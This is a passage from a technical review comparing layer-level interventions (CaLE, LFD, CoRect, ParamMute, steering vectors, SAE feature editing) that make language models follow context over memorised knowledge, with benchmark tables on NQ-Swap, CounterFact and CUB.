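| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.52 | 59.43 | 60.52 | 53.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.13 | 58.02 | 58.58 | 53.38 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.27 | 65.01 | 63.03 | 52.33 |

With labels, CaLE-A improved every model's EM by 9 to 16 points. F1 rose about as much. In Llama 2 7B, for example, it rose 9.9 points, compared with 10.1 for EM. The models therefore seem to give the passage's answer more often, because if CaLE had mainly trimmed extra words from answers that were already right, EM would have risen much more than F1.

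CaLE's advantage over IRCAN is less convincing. CaLE was 5.5 points ahead in Llama 2 7B but only about 1 point ahead in Llama 3.1 8B and half a point in Mistral 7B, and IRCAN was 2 points ahead in Gemma 2 9B. CaLE-R scored below IRCAN in three of the four models. CaLE and IRCAN both used labelled answers, so the comparison is reasonably fair, and they probably work about equally well on this test except in Llama 2 7B.

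Without labels, the gains shrank to between 4 and 5 points, and in Llama 2 7B the amplified layer was 26 instead of 15. Some of the remaining gain may have little to do with conflict, because the same rule also raised scores on the original NQ passages by 1.3 to 3.4 points.

The gap between a model's scores on NQ and NQ-Swap helps distinguish better reading in general from better handling of false answers. The measure is imperfect because NQ-Swap contains only questions whose answers are named entities. In the unmodified Llama 2 7B, the gap was 22 points. CaLE-A reduced it to 14 points with labels but only to 19 without. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, CaLE-A without labels narrowed the gap by about 1 point, so it may have slightly improved the models' reading in general without making them much more likely to follow context that contradicts their memory.

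Yuan and colleagues don't report results for CAD or COIECD on NQ-Swap. This is a significant omission, because CAD needs no labels and its developers designed it partly for this kind of conflict. Ma and colleagues did test CAD on NQ-Swap, where it raised the EM of Mistral 7B from 44.5% to 65.7%, a gain of 21 points. CaLE-A's gains for the same model were 9 points with labels and 4 without. On the original NQ, though, CAD cut the model's score from 46.3% to 33.5%, while CaLE-A raised it by 3 points in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. CAD might therefore work better than CaLE when passages contradict the model's memory, but be riskier when they don't.

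This comparison is rough because the two groups evidently set up their tests differently. The unmodified Mistral 7B scored 46.3% on NQ in one paper and 77.3% in the other. CAD has also performed differently in other published tests. *FIDES* (2026) reports that on NQ-Swap, CAD raised Llama 2 7B's score for following the context from 66.8% to 75.5% but lowered its EM from 32.1% to 28.6%. Only a test of both methods with the same prompts and models would settle which is better.

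### Results on NQ, SQuAD and StrategyQA

The gains were smaller on the three sets with genuine passages. The table shows EM (accuracy for StrategyQA) for the unmodified models and for CaLE-A with labels.

| Model | NQ | SQuAD | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75.84 → 78.19 | 61.37 → 64.62 | 80.41 → 83.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.94 → 80.44 | 64.93 → 67.38 | 85.86 → 88.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.32 → 80.69 | 63.97 → 66.42 | 87.26 → 89.16 |
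| Gemma 2 9B | 78.49 → 79.94 | 61.42 → 67.92 | 84.86 → 90.41 |

Most of these gains are between 1.5 and 3.5 points, and the two larger ones are in Gemma 2 9B. All twelve results are positive, so amplification probably has a real but modest effect, even though a single gain of 2 points could be chance. Amplification also didn't harm performance on StrategyQA, where a model has to combine several facts and might need its late layers more.

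IRCAN had little effect on these datasets. On StrategyQA, it left Llama 2 7B's score unchanged, raised Llama 3.1 8B's by 1.2 points, and slightly lowered those of the other two models. The contrast with NQ-Swap suggests that IRCAN's neurons matter mainly when the passage conflicts with the model's memory, whereas CaLE has a broader but weaker effect.

Choosing the layer with labels rarely helped here. The supervised and unsupervised versions of CaLE-A scored within about a point of each other in eleven of the twelve cases. On NQ in Gemma 2 9B, the two rules picked layers 32 and 39, yet the scores were 79.94% and 79.75%. The exception was SQuAD in Gemma 2 9B, where labels added 3 points. In one case labels led to a worse choice, with CaLE-R scoring 64.1% on SQuAD in Mistral 7B with the supervised layer and 65.7% with the unsupervised one. A developer who expects mostly truthful documents could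 therefore probably skip the labelling, but one who wants the model to accept surprising documents would still need it.

### Amplifying other parts of a layer

To see what drives the improvement, Yuan and colleagues separately amplified the hidden state, the attention heads' output, and the feed-forward layer's output in Llama 2 7B. They did this at each layer on CounterFact, with factors from 0.5 to 16.

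Amplifying the hidden state in the deep layers improved performance, but doing so in the early layers harmed it. Amplification factors between 4 and 6 worked best. Amplifying attention or feed-forward outputs gave erratic results and little improvement at any layer. Yuan and colleagues suggest that attention is so finely balanced that amplification disrupts it, and that amplifying a feed-forward layer strengthens all the facts it stores, useful or not.

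CaLE's equivalence to weakening every later layer offers a simpler explanation. Multiplying only layer 20's attention output by 5 gives

$$h'_{20} = h_{19} + 5\,a_{20} + m'_{20}$$

where $m'_{20}$ is the feed-forward layer's response to the changed input. One layer's attention output is usually small compared with everything already in the stream, so the later layers keep most of their influence. If CaLE works by weakening those layers, amplifying a single component should do little, as the experiment found. This also explains the harm in early layers. Amplifying layer 2 weakens nearly the whole network, including the layers that have yet to read the passage.

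The results don't show which late components cause the errors. Researchers could test this by dividing only the late attention outputs by 5 in one run and only the late feed-forward outputs by 5 in another. If weakening the feed-forward layers alone gave most of CaLE's improvement, that would support the common account that these layers overwrite the passage's answer with a memorised one.

The reported convergence of all factors near 70% at layers 20 to 25 can't include a factor of 1, which leaves the model unmodified at 54%. For larger factors, it means that the exact setting hardly matters. The main results show amplification outperforming early exit, with CaLE-A scoring 74.98% at layer 25 with a factor of 5, but a score near 70% would make the two methods about equal. Yuan and colleagues don't explain the difference of about 5 points, which might come from a loose reading of the graph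 or a different sample of questions.

The researchers used a factor of 5 for CounterFact, in the middle of the range that worked best there, and 3 for the other sets. They don't say how they chose 3 or whether they tuned either value on questions separate from the test set.

### Untested conditions

The largest model in these experiments has 9 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to larger models. Shi, Han and colleagues found that CAD's benefit on NQ-Swap grew with size in a family of models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, perhaps because larger models rely more on knowledge from training. CaLE's benefit might also grow with size, or CaLE might work poorly in large models because they depend too heavily on their late layers. In *Resonant Context Anchoring*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent method on Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion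 parameters. Their method amplifies what attention copies from the passage instead of a whole hidden state.

The CaLE experiments also leave out reasoning models and long answers. NQ and SQuAD answers are usually a name, a date or a short phrase, and StrategyQA answers are just "true" or "false". Weakening the late layers could do more harm in a long reply, where the model must get hundreds of words right. In the 12-layer model mentioned earlier, much of the accuracy on ordinary text came from the last five layers. Yuan and colleagues don't measure fluency or test whether an amplified model can still write a coherent paragraph.

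The results for CAD show that a method's performance on short answers is a poor guide to its performance on longer text. In Ma and colleagues' tests, CAD improved Llama 3 8B's score on NQ-Swap by 19 points but made its summaries of news articles less faithful. On the CNN-DailyMail set, AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether the source supports a text, fell from 91.5 to 76.9. Shi, Han and colleagues had earlier found that CAD improved the quality and factual consistency of news summaries in all eight models they tested. Even for a well-studied method, the effect on longer text depends heavily on the model and the set-up.

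Every passage in the CaLE experiments also contains the reference answer, though real search results often lack it. CaLE strengthens whichever answer leads at the selected layer, so it could make a model more confident in a name that appears in an unrelated document. Other researchers have tested COIECD on irrelevant passages.

A useful test that needs no new data would put CounterFact's unused false statements in the prompts and keep only the facts that a model recalls without a passage. This would show whether the large gains persist when the passage contradicts something the model knows.

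### Replications and later comparisons

The CaLE paper appeared at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in July 2025, but its results don't seem to have been independently replicated. Later papers on the same problem make comparisons with other methods. Ma and colleagues, who also modify hidden states, compare their method with CAD, COIECD and AdaCAD, a version of CAD that adjusts its strength to the degree of conflict. *FIDES* includes those three and four others, but not CaLE. Zhao and colleagues compare their method only with the unmodified model and don't discuss CaLE among related methods, though both use amplification. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (November 2026) cites CAD, COIECD and AdaCAD. All published scores for CaLE therefore appear to come from the group that developed it.

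## Other ways to intervene on selected layers

CaLE in effect weakens every layer after the one it selects. Several other methods leave most of the network at normal strength. Layer Fused Decoding adds an intermediate layer's prediction to the final output. CoRect and ParamMute weaken feed-forward layers that seem to push the answer away from the passage. Steering methods add a vector to the hidden state.

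### Adding an intermediate prediction to the final one

Layer Fused Decoding (LFD) comes from Sun and colleagues, whose comparison of prompts with and without the answer suggested that the last layers rely more on memory. At each step, LFD reads a prediction from an intermediate layer $i$ with the logit lens and adds its log-probabilities to those of the last layer $L$:

$$f(t) = \log p_i(t) + \log p_L(t)$$

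A softmax turns the sums back into probabilities. Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a word needs some probability at both layers. In the earlier example with a two-word vocabulary, "Google" had a probability of 88% at layer 26 and 27% at the final layer. The products are 0.24 for "Google" and 0.09 for "Apple", so "Google" has a probability of 73% after rescaling.

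LFD also discards unlikely words. In Sun and colleagues' formula, a word's log-probability at the intermediate layer must reach either a tenth of the last layer's highest log-probability or the last layer's $s$-th highest log-probability, whichever is lower. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a tenth of the highest is never below the highest itself, and only the $s$-th highest has any effect. They probably meant a tenth of the highest probability, in which case implementing the formula as written would give a different filter from the one they intended.

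To choose the layer, LFD applies the logit lens just before and just after each feed-forward layer and computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions, which Sun and colleagues call the internal knowledge score. For each input, LFD selects the layer with the lowest score in the upper half of the model. The rule assumes that a feed-forward layer changes the prediction mainly by adding memorised facts, but the layer could also be processing what attention has just copied from the passage. A layer that comes after memorised facts have overridden the passage would also score low, since it has little left to change.

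LFD is closer to CaLE than it looks. Suppose that LFD normalises the intermediate state as the logit lens usually does, and let $r$ be everything the later layers write, so that $h_L = h_i + r$. Adding the two sets of logits then gives $h_i$ a weight, relative to $r$, of

$$1 + \frac{\lVert h_L\rVert}{\lVert h_i\rVert}$$

If the hidden state doubles in size between the two layers, LFD weights the output as CaLE would with a factor of 3, though neither paper makes this comparison. The remaining difference is that CaLE changes the input to later layers, and therefore their output, while LFD leaves the residual stream unmodified.

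The table gives accuracy on NQ. Sun and colleagues made sure that the documents in each prompt included one with the answer.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Greedy with 12 irrelevant documents added | DoLa | LFD, random layer | LFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.5 | 63.8 | 58.1 | 59.3 | 59.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 52.5 | 52.0 | 37.6 | 48.6 | 54.1 |
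| Qwen3 8B | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.7 | 73.6 | 73.8 |

LFD's gains are small, and in Llama 2 7B, filling the prompt with irrelevant documents worked better. But adding irrelevant documents doesn't help reliably. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several documents, it cut Mistral 7B's accuracy from 53.9% to 28.0%, while LFD raised it to 56.8%.

The layer rule beat a random layer by an average of 3.1 points across the four models and four datasets. About three quarters of that advantage came from DeepSeek 7B, and without that model the average is 1 point. On NQ, the best fixed layer did 1.8% better than the rule, a margin nearly as large as LFD's whole gain in Llama 2 7B, but finding that layer would require labelled questions.

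LFD takes 1.24 times as long per token as greedy decoding and uses 1.41 times as much additional memory. Adding the 12 irrelevant documents takes 3.07 times as long.

These datasets contain mostly genuine passages, so the results don't show whether LFD helps a model use a supplied answer that contradicts its memory. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the error came from misreading the passage, not from a conflict with the model's memory. When asked which battle won Texas its independence, Llama 2 7B answered "18 minutes", which is how long the battle lasted according to the supplied document. With LFD, it correctly named the Battle of San Jacinto. LFD may often help with mistakes of this kind.

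DoLa, the factuality method that made Llama 2 less faithful in Bi and colleagues' tests, does nearly the opposite of LFD. It finds the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the last layer's and subtracts that layer's log-probabilities from the last layer's, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges late. In the two-word example, "Google" leads by 2 at layer 26 and trails by 1 at the last layer. LFD adds these margins, so "Google" leads by 1, whereas DoLa, if it chose layer 26, would subtract the first from the second, and "Google" would trail by 3.

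DoLa scored below greedy decoding in 11 of Sun and colleagues' 16 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the losses were small, but DeepSeek 7B's score fell by 32 points on RGB, a test of how well models use retrieved documents. These losses fit the idea that earlier layers hold useful information from the passage. However, fusing a random layer also lowered DeepSeek 7B's RGB score by 15 points, so both methods may work poorly on this model.

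### Cancelling a feed-forward layer's opposition

LFD outweighs the output of the late layers, whereas CoRect tries to remove the harmful part of that output. Ma and colleagues developed CoRect to counter parametric suppression, their term for cases where an answer ranks first at some layer but is overtaken at a later one. The method first picks a target word to protect at every step of the reply.

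The method runs the model once on the full prompt and once on the instruction alone, without the passage or question. At each of the last $k$ layers, it uses the logit lens to measure how much the full prompt raises each word's log-probability, then averages the increases across those layers. It rescales the averages so that the largest absolute value is 1. For the highest-scoring words, it then adds the last layer's attention to the word's occurrences in the context, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$.

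Although it is described as a "filter", the attention score can decide which answer becomes the target. Because the second run leaves out the question as well as the passage, a memorised answer prompted by the question also gets a high first score. Suppose that "Apple" and "Google" each have a probability of 0.001 given the instruction alone, and 0.6 and 0.3 given the full prompt. After rescaling, their first scores are 1 and 0.89, which puts "Apple" ahead. If only "Google" occurs in the passage, it gets an attention score of 1 and "Apple" gets 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the combined scores are 1.89 for "Google" and 1 for "Apple", so "Google" becomes the target.

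Let $w$ be the output matrix's column for the target and $m_l$ the output of a feed-forward layer. Where $m_l \cdot w$ is negative, the layer directly lowers the target's logit, and CoRect adds

$$\phi_l = -\alpha\,\frac{m_l \cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes exactly the part of $m_l$ that points against $w$. For example, if $w = (1, 0)$ and $m_l = (-2, 3)$, CoRect adds $(2, 0)$, which leaves $(0, 3)$. A larger $\alpha$ would make the result point partly toward $w$. On NQ, accuracy peaked at $\alpha = 1$.

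CoRect removes the later layers' opposition to "Google" but not their support for "Apple". In the earlier example where the later layers only add support for "Apple", there would be no negative contribution for CoRect to cancel, so it would leave a wrong answer that CaLE can correct.

A negative value of $m_l \cdot w$ doesn't prove suppression, either. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. If a layer lowers the logits for "Google" and "Apple" by 2 each, the gap between them stays the same, but cancelling the reduction for "Google" alone raises it by 2 relative to "Apple". CoRect may therefore work partly by promoting its target, although Ma and colleagues describe it at $\alpha = 1$ as pure "disinhibition".

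CoRect checked its choice of layers against causal tracing, an established technique that corrupts a prompt and then restores one layer's normal state. Its selection rule found over 70% of the layers whose restoration lowered the probability of the right answer. That figure alone is hard to interpret, because a rule that selected every layer would find them all.

The table gives exact match for CoRect, context-aware decoding (CAD) and the unmodified models.

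| Model | NQ: greedy | NQ: CAD | NQ: CoRect | NQ-Swap: greedy | NQ-Swap: CAD | NQ-Swap: CoRect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 68.72 | 68.17 | 71.22 | 60.67 | 80.10 | 79.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.49 | 67.28 | 72.74 | 70.54 | 79.37 | 80.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.34 | 33.50 | 56.31 | 44.51 | 65.72 | 70.37 |
| Llama 2 13B | 44.15 | 46.88 | 49.01 | 49.29 | 74.59 | 76.52 |

On NQ-Swap, CoRect and CAD scored within a point of each other on two models, a gap about as large as chance would produce with 4,000 questions. CoRect did clearly better on the original passages, where it improved every model while CAD made three of the four worse. CoRect also avoided the damage that CAD did to summaries. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, it raised Llama 3 8B's AlignScore from 77.7 to 83.3, while CAD lowered it to 67.0.

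Ma and colleagues tested having the model output the target word directly, without the intervention. This scored lower than CoRect in every model and produced names such as "liba Gaga", where CoRect gave "Lady Gaga". An imperfect target does less harm with CoRect because the model can still choose another word.

CoRect needs several passes through the model for each token and access to the model's internal vectors. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the extra delay and suggest reusing stored computations to limit it, but they don't measure the delay.

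### Muting whole feed-forward layers

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, go further and switch off entire feed-forward layers, then fine-tune the model to work without them. Their rule for choosing layers uses the share of a layer's neurons with a positive activation, averaged over the tokens of a response. Call this share $R_l$. They compare it between unfaithful and faithful responses:

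$$\Delta R_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unfaithful}}[R_l] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{faithful}}[R_l]$$

In Llama 3 8B, the gap was clearest in layers 20 to 29 of 32. ParamMute sets the feed-forward output to zero in the eight layers with the largest gaps.

This gap may reflect the difference between facts the model recalls wrongly and facts it recalls correctly, rather than how much it relies on memory. To build their dataset, Huang and colleagues asked the model each question several times without a passage and kept its most common answer. GPT-4o and another model then judged whether this answer conflicted with the passage. If it did, the response counted as unfaithful. The responses in both groups therefore came from memory.

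The muting does have a causal effect. It made the unfaithful answers less probable, as it should if these layers help to produce them. Fine-tuning then minimises the average of two losses. One is the usual loss for predicting the right answer $y$ from the question $q$ and passage $c$. The other is

$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma - \log P(y \mid q, c) + \log P(y \mid q)\big)$$

which is zero once the passage raises the answer's log-probability by at least $\gamma$. The model can satisfy this condition by using the passage better, or by becoming worse at answering without it.

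The next table averages results over the benchmark's six question sets, using only questions where the model's remembered answer contradicts an accurate passage. Context recall measures how often replies contain the passage's answer, and memory recall measures how often they contain the remembered answer.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Context recall | Memory recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4 | 10.9 |
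| Muting only | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Fine-tuning only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Muting and fine-tuning | 69.5 | 6.2 |
| Same, with random feed-forward layers muted | 67.7 | 7.2 |
| Same, with attention muted instead | 68.4 | 6.8 |

Either muting or fine-tuning alone achieves nearly all of the benefit. After fine-tuning, muting raises context recall by only 0.07 points and lowers memory recall by 0.8 points. The choice of layers matters mainly for avoiding harm, since muting random layers is worse than muting none. Muting attention comes within about a point of muting feed-forward layers, so the results support the common account of where memory overrides context less strongly than Huang and colleagues suggest.

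ParamMute also generalised to ConFiQA, a set of deliberately false passages, raising context recall on single-step questions from 26.2% to 81.2%. A simpler method, fine-tuning on falsified passages, reached 82.0% but produced slightly more memorised answers.

With the passage supplied, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on the right answers rose from 7.4 to 46.9 after muting, then fell to 1.6 after fine-tuning. Muting alone made the right answer much less probable on average, even though more replies contained it. Without a passage, perplexity rose from 28 to 262 after muting and became too large to report after fine-tuning. The resulting model depends on its passage, which could be a serious drawback if a search finds nothing useful.

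### Adding a direction to the hidden state

Steering adds the same vector to the hidden state for every question. The vector is usually found by taking a difference in means, which requires two sets of prompts and no training. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) used this method to look for one direction that controls the choice between context and memory in many kinds of task.

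They paired questions such as "What is the capital of France?" with the same question after a false statement that the capital is Lyon. They kept questions that the model answered correctly alone, in five wordings, but answered falsely after the statement. At one layer, they averaged the hidden states at the last token for each kind of prompt and took the difference:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{question only}} - \bar h_{\text{with passage}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

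A positive $\alpha$ makes the model rely more on its memory, and a negative $\alpha$ makes it rely more on the passage. The intervention adds one vector at one position, so it takes almost no extra compute.

They chose the layer where the cosine similarity between the two averages was lowest, excluding the final layer. This was layer 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, and layer 21 in Qwen3 8B. When they steered at each layer in turn, the effects were strongest near the selected layers.

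Only one of the two sets of prompts contains passages, so $v$ might represent only the presence of text before the question. Lou and colleagues tested this by learning directions from passages that agreed with the model's answer and from irrelevant passages. These directions were similar to the original, with cosines of about 0.88 to 0.90, but had weaker effects. On MacNoise, a set of questions with altered passages, the original direction, learned from conflicting passages, raised the share of context-based answers from 27.4% to 44.5%. The directions from agreeing and irrelevant passages raised it to 31.2% and 34.0%, respectively, so part of the effect seems specific to conflict.

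A direction learned on NQ-Swap also helped on other benchmarks, though unevenly. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the share of context-based answers from 30.0% to 53.3% on MemoTrap but only from 60.0% to 60.7% on CounterFact. On RGB's 100 questions with false passages, the score rose from 62% to 82%. Gains on tests of conversational memory and instruction-following were mostly a few points or less, but some were larger. Qwen3 8B, for example, rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on LoCoMo-Plus, which tests links between distant parts of a conversation.

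Stronger steering may make more of the model's replies invalid. On MacNoise, the number of valid replies fell from 1,047 to 706 at the chosen strength and to 147 at the next strength in the table. If the reported percentages count only valid replies, the rise from 27.3% to 43.8% at the chosen strength represents an increase from about 286 to 309 context-based answers. On ParaConflict, a set of synthetic factual conflicts, the number of such answers would have fallen from about 1,400 to 1,280, even though the percentage rose from 81.8% to 98.8%. The gain on MemoTrap remains after this correction.

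Lou and colleagues also say that they fixed the strengths using NQ-Swap alone, yet this table marks a different strength as chosen for several datasets. When there was no conflict, steering towards the context made Llama 3.1 8B fail on 8% to 15% of the questions it had answered correctly without steering, depending on the dataset.

### Editing sparse features

A hidden state mixes many kinds of information, so shifting it along one direction may change more than the choice of source. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, try to avoid this with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

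$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i f_i$$

Most of the activations $z_i$ are zero, and ideally each vector $f_i$, called a feature, has a single meaning.

Their method, SpARE, first collects conflicts in which the model followed the passage and others in which it followed its memory. It keeps the features whose activations have the most mutual information with that outcome, and notes each one's average activation in the cases it favours. To push the model towards the passage, SpARE lowers the memory features and raises the context features. With $z_i^M$ and $z_i^C$ as the average activations for the two kinds of feature, the amounts are

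$$z_i^- = \min(z_i,\, z_i^M), \qquad z_i^+ = \max(z_i^C - z_i,\, 0)$$

If a memory feature has an activation of 3 and an average of 2, SpARE subtracts 2. If a context feature has an activation of 1 and an average of 4, it adds 3. It then converts these changes into a vector, which it adds to the hidden state. Replacing the hidden state with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction reduced accuracy almost to zero, because the reconstruction loses too much information.

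Zhao and colleagues' method, SpARE, edits several layers at the last position of the prompt. They chose the layers by performance on a development set, settling on 12 to 15 in Llama 2 7B, 13 to 16 in Llama 3 8B, and 23 to 25 and 29 to 31 in Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma, they changed fewer than 0.05% of the features. They report gains of 10% over earlier methods that edit hidden states and 15% over contrastive decoding. SpARE takes little compute to run if trained autoencoders already exist for the model, but the researchers had to train their own for Llama 2 7B.

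Even SpARE's small selection of features may be too large. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) raised features one at a time in two layers of Gemma 2 9B. Some single features corrected more answers than all of SpARE's features for that layer together. Mutual information identifies features that accompany faithful answers, including many that are only active because other features activate them.

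Zhang and colleagues' method increases the activation of each candidate feature and records which other features become more active. It favours features that many others activate, then steers with them in the layer where they work best and in earlier layers. Eight features were enough for Gemma. Accuracy was 18% higher on average than with the best method that edits features in bulk. Zhang and colleagues attribute SpARE's weak result for Gemma on MacNoise to its choice of layers, because testing many features together is a poor way to judge how useful a layer is.

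They tested only on questions where the model had ignored the passage, so their scores are the share of failures each method corrected. SpARE corrected 68.8% of Llama 3 8B's failures on NQ-Swap, while CAD corrected only 8.2%. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, CAD must have corrected at least 49% of the instruction-tuned version's failures to produce the gain in the table above. Because CAD's results differ so much between the two tests, scores from different papers are almost useless for ranking these methods.

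Lou and colleagues compare steering methods under a single set-up, including ContextFocus, another 2026 method, which finds its layer by search. The table gives the percentage of replies on NQ-Swap that contain only the passage's answer.

| Model | Unsteered | ContextFocus | SpARE | Lou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4 | 56.8 | 52.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.7 | 42.3 | 54.4 | 56.0 |
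| Gemma 2 9B | 52.6 | 58.1 | 68.3 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.8 | 51.2 | 55.9 | 60.2 |

No method performs best in every case, and the simple difference in means does about as well as editing sparse features. The comparison does not include CaLE, LFD or CoRect.

### Whether the methods choose the same layers

They often don't. The table lists the layers each method selected in 32-layer Llama models and the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B. CaLE's layers are for NQ-Swap.

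| Method | What the rule looks for | Llama | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaLE, supervised | Highest accuracy when amplified | 19 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 29 |
| CaLE, unsupervised | Largest change caused by the passage | 23 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 25 |
| LFD | Smallest change by the feed-forward layer | Around 26 (Llama 2 7B) | – |
| ParamMute | More active neurons in unfaithful answers | Eight, around 20–29 (Llama 3 8B) | – |
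| SpARE | Best development-set results | 13–16 (Llama 3 8B) | 23–25 and 29–31 |
| Key Path Identification | Most effective single features | 23 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 28 |
| Difference in means | Widest angle between average states | 10 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 16 |

Researchers number layers from either 0 or 1, so a difference of one between reported layers is not meaningful. Larger differences are partly expected because the interventions have different requirements. CaLE and LFD must be applied after the hidden state contains the passage's answer. A steering vector can be added earlier, where it can still influence which parts of the prompt later attention heads attend to. Amplifying layer 10 with CaLE would weaken those heads. ParamMute selects layers to remove, so its choices overlap with the layers that CaLE weakens.

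Rules for the same intervention can also conflict. *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, November 2026) studied this with vectors that give a model a personality trait. The tests are yes-or-no questions, and each pair of examples has one answer that fits the trait and one that doesn't. The steering vector is the difference between the two hidden states, averaged over all pairs.

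An existing rule, LayerNavigator, prefers layers where the two groups of hidden states are well separated and the displacements point the same way. TopoSteer prefers layers where the displacements are spread out. Its score is the shortest total length of lines that would connect them all, a quantity from topology. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the two preferences can conflict. If the variation between examples grows by a factor $\sigma$ while the group averages stay fixed, TopoSteer's score grows in proportion to $\sigma$, but the separation part of LayerNavigator's score shrinks:

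$$D = \frac{B}{B + \sigma^2 W}$$

where $B$ is the variation between the groups and $W$ the variation within them. With $B = W = 1$, doubling $\sigma$ from 1 to 2 lowers $D$ from 0.5 to 0.2. It isn't obvious why more spread should be better, since one average vector describes widely spread displacements less well.

The choice of layers can make a large difference. When the researchers steered Qwen2.5 3B towards conscientiousness at three layers, the average probability of the answer that fits the trait was 52% with the layers LayerNavigator picked (21 to 23) and 85% with those picked by a variant of TopoSteer (33 to 35). Overall, though, TopoSteer is not clearly better. Nguyen and colleagues count 10 wins, 4 losses and a tie against LayerNavigator when steering all the selected layers at once, but this count uses the better of two TopoSteer variants each time. The standard version alone has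 7 wins, 7 losses and a tie.

The best layer to intervene on may depend on the question. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, tried all 4,960 sets of three layers on each question in similar personality tests. The best set for each question usually beat the best fixed set. They also trained a small network to rank the layers from the prompt alone. On questions with room for improvement, the network achieved 93% of the gain from trying every set in Llama 3 8B and 66% in Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model.

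Most of this benefit didn't require fine-grained choices of layers. Nelwan and Wicaksono built a simpler system with two fixed sets of layers, one for questions where a classifier predicted that "yes" fitted the trait and one for questions where it predicted "no". With three layers per question, the layer-ranking network beat this system in 4 of 12 comparisons on Llama and in none of 12 on Aya. Different sets of layers often worked about equally well, apparently because the steering vectors in the middle layers point in similar directions and can substitute for one another.

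Neither personality study tested reliance on context, but the LFD results hint at similar redundancy, since a random layer did nearly as well as the chosen one in three of four models. Whether a rule picks layer 23 or layer 26 may therefore make very little difference. The gap between layers 10 and 23 in Llama 3.1 8B is harder to dismiss, and no study seems to have compared all of these rules using the same intervention on context reliance.

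## Independent tests, and cases where following the context is wrong

The developers of a faithfulness method usually choose its tests, and in nearly all of those tests the passage contains the expected answer. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared several methods under common conditions and included passages that don't answer the question. They had no part in developing these methods, except for adaptive contrastive decoding, which Kim, one of the two lead authors, helped develop.

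### Seven techniques and three kinds of passage

CUB covers 11 models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, six versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, Cohere's Command A, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The test items come from CounterFact (2,499), NQ (4,945) and DRUID (4,302). DRUID is a fact-checking set in which the model reads a claim and some evidence from the internet, then answers "True", "False" or, if the evidence is insufficient, "None".

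An accurate passage supports the reference answer, a conflicting one contradicts what the model remembers, and an irrelevant one doesn't help answer the question. CUB's conflicting CounterFact passages contain false statements, such as that Barack Obama was born in France, so they are a harder test of faithfulness than the true CounterFact statements that Yuan and colleagues used for CaLE. For NQ, the irrelevant passage comes from the same Wikipedia page as the answer, so it often looks relevant.

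The main measure is the binary context utilisation score. If $\hat t$ is the token the model outputs, $t_C$ the one the passage supports and $t_M$ the one the model outputs with no passage, then

$$\text{BCU} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat t = t_C \text{ and the passage is accurate or conflicting}\\ 1 & \text{if } \hat t = t_M \text{ and the passage is irrelevant}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

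Hagström and colleagues average this score over all items with the same kind of passage. With an irrelevant passage, a model scores 1 for keeping its original answer, even if that answer is wrong. In 244 (about 14%) of the NQ items with passages labeled irrelevant, most of the models switched to the right answer after reading the passage. Some of those passages were probably relevant after all, and the models lost points for using them.

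Two of the seven techniques use PH3, which removes attention heads that favour either memory or context. A third, COIECD, applies contrastive decoding only to some words. Adaptive contrastive decoding (ACD) also combines the model's predictions with and without the passage, but uses entropy to give more weight to the more certain one. The remaining techniques are fine-tuning on a mixture of passage types, a prompt chosen from 12 candidates, and a "multi-agent" procedure in which copies of the model judge whether the passage is relevant and whether the answer is faithful to it, and the model then corrects itself.

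The table gives scores for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, in percent.

| Technique | CounterFact, conflicting | CounterFact, irrelevant | NQ, accurate | NQ, conflicting | NQ, irrelevant | DRUID, accurate | DRUID, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 84.5 | 76.2 | 65.0 | 31.0 | 87.8 | 57.1 |
| Chosen prompt | 98.6 | 35.3 | 75.8 | 66.7 | 29.1 | 87.8 | 57.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 62.3 | 81.0 | 59.6 | 52.7 | 48.1 | 96.4 | 13.2 |
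| Multi-agent | 11.6 | 100.0 | 66.1 | 52.2 | 73.3 | 58.6 | 63.2 |
| PH3, towards context | 84.0 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 64.4 | 26.9 | 86.9 | 54.7 |
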